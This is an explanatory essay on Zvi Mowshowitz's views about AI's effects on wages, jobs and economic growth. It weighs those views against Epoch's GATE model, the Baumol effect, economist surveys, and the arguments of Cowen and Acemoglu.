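In a hypothetical example, an AI system can use an hour of computing to draft either 100 contracts or 20 letters, while a person can draft one contract or one letter in an hour. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five contracts for each letter it writes, and the person gives up only one. More gets done if the person writes letters and the AI drafts contracts. In 2024, the economics writer Noah Smith used this principle to argue that if computing power stays scarce, AI will be reserved for its most valuable tasks and people can earn good wages doing the rest.

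The principle guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but not that it pays a living wage. If an hour of computing costs $2, the AI can produce letters for 10 cents each, and nobody will pay a person more than that. The person's best option is then to write letters for 10 cents an hour, but an employer wouldn't hire them even at that wage, because checking the letters would cost more. If an hour of computing costs $400, a letter costs $20, and the person can make a living. So Smith's conclusion depends on computing staying expensive compared with what it can produce.

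Mowshowitz makes the same point in terms of supply and demand: "Labor is paid well if and only if it is the scarce resource". He agrees that labor is scarce now, and that many people with few skills can therefore still find work at a wage they can survive on. If AI made labor plentiful, wages and employment would both fall.

Some people use comparative advantage in a narrower sense, to argue that experienced workers are safe because they have judgement that AI lacks. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* calls this "a senior worker's luxury" and predicts that it will protect fewer and fewer people, higher and higher up the hierarchy. There is faint evidence of this in the Stanford data. Among workers aged 26 to 30 at firms that the economists followed from 2021, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 7 points behind the least exposed.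 At firms they followed from 2018, the gap was about 5 points and could be chance. The gap shrinks in both sets of firms once they allow for education. It could also be a delayed effect of the original hiring slump, because people who couldn't get a first job at 24 in 2023 were 27 in 2026.

### Jobs that vanish or become fake

Mowshowitz set out his longer-term view again in June 2026, when the AI policy writers Anton Leicht and Dean Ball proposed a set of policies for AI and jobs in *Betting on Humans* (2026). They argue that nobody can know what AI will do to employment, and that the early signs of mass displacement would look much like the ordinary job turnover of an industrial revolution. They want governments to stop taxing human labor more heavily than AI, support training, and measure the job market better. They also suggest preparing a subsidy for junior jobs, so that firms keep looking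 for ways to use young workers. They oppose bans on automation and other attempts to preserve existing jobs.

In *AI #171*, his weekly post of 4 June, Mowshowitz agreed with much of this. He welcomed equal taxation and better measurement, and was even more sceptical about retraining than Leicht and Ball were. He liked the idea of a subsidy for junior jobs, but warned that firms might replace senior workers with subsidised juniors, and that a young worker with no future at a firm could easily be worth less than nothing to it. He preferred to raise the money with a tax on consumption rather than the higher corporate taxes that Leicht and Ball suggested.

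Mowshowitz's main objection was that their plan assumes people will remain productive enough for taxes to solve the problem, which he doesn't expect. If humans stay in control of AI, he thinks governments could redistribute enough to keep everyone fed and housed, "but the jobs will vanish, or they will be rather fully fake". In 2025 he had already predicted eventual unemployment, but now he also doubted that the remaining jobs would be real. We can't judge from the 2026 employment data whether he is right, because AI hasn't yet taken over most of the work that people would turn to next. He supports the subsidy anyway, as a way to help young people while employers still have some use for them.

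## Why does he think most economists' growth forecasts are too low?

Mowshowitz thinks most economists' forecasts make sense only if AI stops improving fairly soon. In March 2025 he wrote a post about people who don't "feel the AGI", meaning they don't take the prospect of powerful AI seriously. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can.) He called very high growth "highly plausible" if AI keeps improving, people use it for human ends and nobody loses control of it. He doubts the last condition will be met, so his claim is about how fast the economy could grow if it were.

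Differences between growth rates matter more than they seem to, because growth compounds. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years. At 10% it doubles in about seven years, and at 30% in under three.

### Epoch's 30%

The 30% figure comes from GATE, a model that the research group Epoch AI had just published. In GATE, companies buy computing power, which lets AI do more of the economy's tasks. This raises output, and companies reinvest some of the gains in more computing power. With Epoch's default settings, growth reaches about 30% a year within two decades. Epoch called such outcomes "surprisingly hard to avoid" when users change the settings.

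Epoch's model left out regulation and any innovation outside AI. Mowshowitz welcomed the model but worried that, by omitting legal and social obstacles, Epoch "has not modeled the questions we should be most interested in". He wanted to know what to expect if AI does *not* take off. This is a good criticism, because fast growth is hardly surprising if AI can do every job and nobody stops it. It's much harder to predict what happens when AI could do a doctor's job but the law still requires a doctor.

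Even the model's builders have been less confident of explosive growth than its default result implies. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper in which Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, and Tamay Besiroglu gave explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100, assuming that someone develops AI able to replace human labor broadly.

### The objections he answers

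Mowshowitz thinks many objections to explosive growth have no bearing on how much an economy with superintelligence could produce. Some people say such growth sounds like science fiction or that technology is always overhyped, and some would rather not think about what it would mean. Another objection is that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He agrees, but sets that aside here.

He takes other objections more seriously. AI might stall, but he sees no reason why it should stall at about human level. Robots might prove too difficult, but he thinks that forecasting AI without robotics is like forecasting the steam engine without railroads. Some people object that building things and running experiments takes time. He replies that automated processes could become very fast, and that people often think they need a physical experiment when they don't. He calls most claims about the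 limits of what intelligence can do a "Skill Issue", meaning that something cleverer would get around the obstacle. He also doubts that people will soon run out of things worth buying.

These replies are most convincing for full superintelligence, which would also be better than people at designing robots and planning experiments. They are much weaker for AI that is excellent at most things but poor at a few. Mowshowitz described the post as a quick sketch and conceded that someone who made enough pessimistic assumptions could reach a growth forecast of about 2% a year. He didn't estimate how much regulation would slow growth, although he had just criticised Epoch for leaving it out.

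### Is two points a year optimistic?

Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the jobs plan that Mowshowitz reviewed in June 2026, expected AI to add 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points a year to growth for about 20 years, starting in the late 2020s. He called this "wildly optimistic and bullish". It is high by most economists' standards, but Mowshowitz thinks those standards are wrong. Over 20 years, the extra growth would make the economy 35% to 64% larger than it would otherwise be. Mowshowitz compared that to turning Portugal into the Netherlands and thought it far too little for 20 years of such a technology.

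The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked Ball if he thought even superintelligence couldn't produce 10% growth. Ball replied that no AI would be better than people at *everything*, because people would still be better at giving massages, performing Shakespeare and saying sorry. He then added that he had meant only software, which means much of the dispute was about whether to count robots. With robots, he said, 10% growth was "certainly" imaginable, particularly in China.

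To show that AI would raise growth by more than most economists forecast even if it did only non-physical work, Mowshowitz asked Claude what would happen if AI automated 80% of non-physical tasks. Claude estimated 5.5 extra percentage points of growth a year, which, if sustained for 20 years, would make the economy almost three times as large as it would otherwise be. This is very weak evidence, because Mowshowitz doesn't report the assumptions behind the number or how long the growth would last, and a chatbot might well give a different answer if asked again.

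### The Baumol effect

The best reply came from a reader of the March post, who said Mowshowitz had left out the most important objection, the Baumol effect. When one sector improves much faster than the rest, its products get cheap. People don't want unlimited amounts of them, so they spend a growing share of their money on whatever is still expensive. The economy's growth is an average weighted by spending, so the fast sector counts for less as its share of spending shrinks.

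Suppose productivity grows by 50% a year in one sector and by 10% in another. If people spend equally on both, average growth is 30%. If the fast sector's share of spending falls to a tenth, the average drops to 14% (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10), even though neither sector has slowed down.

The reader quoted the economist Ben Jones, who points out that in 2018 a farmer with one combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Agriculture was once about half of American GDP and is now a couple of percent. Conversable Economist (2025) quotes economists who describe the same pattern, in which sectors with faster productivity growth have tended to shrink as a share of GDP. GATE can't show this effect because all tasks in the model go into making a single consumer good.

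Another reader answered that the Baumol effect just names the slowest sector, and someone still has to say which sector that is and why AI can't speed it up. A pre-industrial farmer could have used the same argument to prove that 3% growth was impossible. This is a fair point, since the effect doesn't require growth to stay near 2%, but it does mean that amazing progress in some sectors is not enough.

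### How much work would AI have to take over?

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, gives a way to put numbers on this. Jones is a leading growth theorist. The paper comes from an institute run by Anthropic, which has an interest in how important people think AI is. It treats tasks as complements, so that more of one task is a poor replacement for another. It sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, at 0.5.

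Suppose AI makes a share *s* of all work free and nothing else improves. In a simple version of their production function, with labor as the only input, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*) if the displaced workers do nothing, and by 1/(1 − *s*)² if they all move to the remaining work. The table also shows the extra yearly growth if the change takes 20 years.

| Share of work that becomes free | Displaced workers stay idle | Displaced workers move to other work |
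|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times the output (1.4% a year) | 1.8 times (2.9%) |
| 50% | 2 times (3.5%) | 4 times (7.2%) |
| 80% | 5 times (8.4%) | 25 times (17.5%) |
| 95% | 20 times (16.2%) | 400 times (34.9%) |

The top row shows how strong the bottleneck is. If AI takes over only a quarter of all work, it adds less than 3 points a year, however capable it is. But Ball's claim that 100% is "radically bigger" than 95% doesn't imply his low forecast, because automating 95% of *all* work would already produce enormous growth. His forecast is more reasonable for software alone. If mental work is half of all work and AI makes 95% of it free while the displaced workers stay idle, output rises to 1.9 times its starting level, or by 3.3% a year.

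Korinek and colleagues' full model is more complex, and it shows that bottlenecks can coexist with very fast growth. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is then 32% higher than it would have been without AI and is growing by 15% a year, with no advances in robotics. That 32% gain is nearly as large as Ball's lower estimate, but it takes about four years instead of 20. In their modest scenario, GDP is only 1.6% higher by 2030. They give no probabilities for either scenario.

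One of their results is awkward for Mowshowitz, who expects AI to speed up discovery across the board. In their model, faster research raises labor productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks. They call this a likely lower bound, since they leave out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

Mowshowitz has a good answer for the bottom row of the table, where almost nothing is left to hold growth back, but he gives no comparable answer for the top two rows in his March post. He says physical limits are mostly a matter of skill, but doesn't estimate how much work AI would have to take over, or how soon, to produce the growth he has in mind.

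### What economists expect from very capable AI

A survey by Karger and colleagues, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, shows the same gap. They questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public. The median economist expected yearly GDP growth of 2.5%, a little above the usual official and private forecasts of about 2%.

Cowen recommended a thread about the results in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Mowshowitz was less impressed, writing in *AI #162* that economists still expected AI to add "about 0.5%" to growth, followed by "Sigh." That figure is presumably the difference between 2.5% and 2%.

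The survey has a more interesting result that he didn't discuss. Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts in a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average. If it happened, their median forecast for growth by 2050 was still only 3.5%. (Experts from all the groups together said around 4%.)

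According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050. In the simple calculation above, AI could add that 25% by making between a tenth and a fifth of all work free. So the economists must expect people to use only a small part of what the AI can do, or something else to go badly wrong.

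Both seem to be true. The economists mentioned slow adoption, power plants and factories that take years to build, an aging population and trade wars. Karger and colleagues had told them that the scenario described what AI could do, and that regulation or social norms might delay its use. Some economists also allowed for war, social collapse or AI destroying humanity, which Mowshowitz had excluded from his own argument. The economists were far from certain, with an 80% range for growth of 1% to 7%.

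Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement came mainly from what they thought highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from how soon they expected it. This is a problem for Mowshowitz's diagnosis. If he persuaded the median economist that rapid progress was certain, their growth forecast would rise by about one percentage point. Perhaps the economists nominally accepted the scenario without really imagining it, but we can't tell from the survey.

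### Cowen and Acemoglu disagree with him for different reasons

Tyler Cowen expects AI to add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, which he calls "very much a guess". Responding to Cowen's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in January 2025, Mowshowitz wrote that this number made sense to him only if AI "fizzles" and never gets much better. He accused Cowen of a "Lump of Intelligence fallacy", the assumption that the world has only so much use for intelligence. He also argued that Cowen's own estimates implied more growth than Cowen predicted. For example, if energy is the bottleneck, the economy has to grow a lot before energy limits it.

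But Cowen wasn't assuming a fizzle. A few weeks later, in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he said that none of his views depended on pessimism about AI models. He thinks the slowness comes from people, and the slow approval of new drugs is just one example. When people and AI work together, the people soon become the weakest members of the team, so that much of the AI's extra intelligence goes to waste. Large parts of the economy belong to government or depend on its subsidies, and will adopt AI slowly. (To anyone who doubts this, he recommends a university faculty meeting.)

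Cowen also points out that American growth has stayed close to 2% through huge changes in technology. In his reply to the interview, Mowshowitz cites China as proof that much faster growth is possible. China is an imperfect example because it could copy technology that richer countries already had. Samuel Hammond, who joined the exchange with Ball, argues that AGI would put rich countries in a similar position, since they would suddenly have far better technology than their factories and equipment were built for. He thinks growth of 10% to 20% is possible for a while, but not before the early 2030s.

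Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, gives a much lower estimate than Cowen. As MIT Sloan explains, he started from research suggesting that AI could replace or assist with nearly 20% of all tasks, and assumed that only about a quarter of those would be profitable. In Fortune (2024), he put the resulting share at 4.6% and multiplied it by an average productivity gain of about 14%. Total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) would therefore rise by only 0.66% over ten years.

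Mowshowitz doesn't seem to have replied to Acemoglu directly, but he has criticised a similar calculation. In *AI #151* (January 2026), he discussed Ali Merali's projection that AI could raise American productivity by about 20% over a decade. She multiplied 20% of tasks by labor's 57% share of costs and a 175% productivity gain. Mowshowitz objected that AI would soon apply to more tasks, that it would save more than labor costs, and that some tasks would become fully automatic. He also said that the amount of labor going into these tasks would rise or fall. A fall would be the Baumol effect.

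His objections apply even more to Acemoglu, whose inputs describe the AI of 2024. Merali's result is about 30 times as large, mostly because she put bigger numbers into a similar formula. Cowen made a related criticism in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), saying Acemoglu got a small number by assuming AI won't do anything new.

Acemoglu had admitted that AI might suddenly become able to do much more than 4.6% of tasks, but he didn't expect it. In June 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that for really huge gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI". Mowshowitz could agree with that. He and Acemoglu mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. Better models could settle that question, but they won't be enough to settle Mowshowitz's dispute with Cowen, who already expects them.

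In *You Better Mechanize*, Mowshowitz replied to former Epoch researchers who expect explosive growth but think AGI is further away than he does. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate all labor, so they have a commercial reason to think that doing so would be very valuable.

### Is it in the productivity figures yet?

In *AI #151*, Mowshowitz called productivity growth "remarkably high". American output per hour had risen at an annualized rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025. He accepted that AI might not be the cause, but said he hadn't heard a plausible alternative.

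Alternatively, a single quarter's figure may not mean much. An annualized rate of 4.9% is what a rise of about 1.2% in three months would come to if it continued for a year.

Daniel Rock, who studies AI's economic effects, offers another explanation in geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. He thinks the AI gains in productivity figures probably come from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to show up in them. If so, Mowshowitz could be right that AI was raising productivity but wrong about which kind of AI was responsible.

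By April 2026 he had a broader argument. The American economy grew by 2.2% in 2025 while adding only 181,000 jobs, and in *AI #162* he found this very hard to explain unless AI was destroying jobs, raising output without creating them, or both. In the same passage he said there was no clean way to separate AI's effects from those of tariffs, war or interest rates. The figures imply that almost all the growth came from higher productivity, but the productivity gain was only about 2% for the year, far below the 4.9% rate that had impressed him in January.
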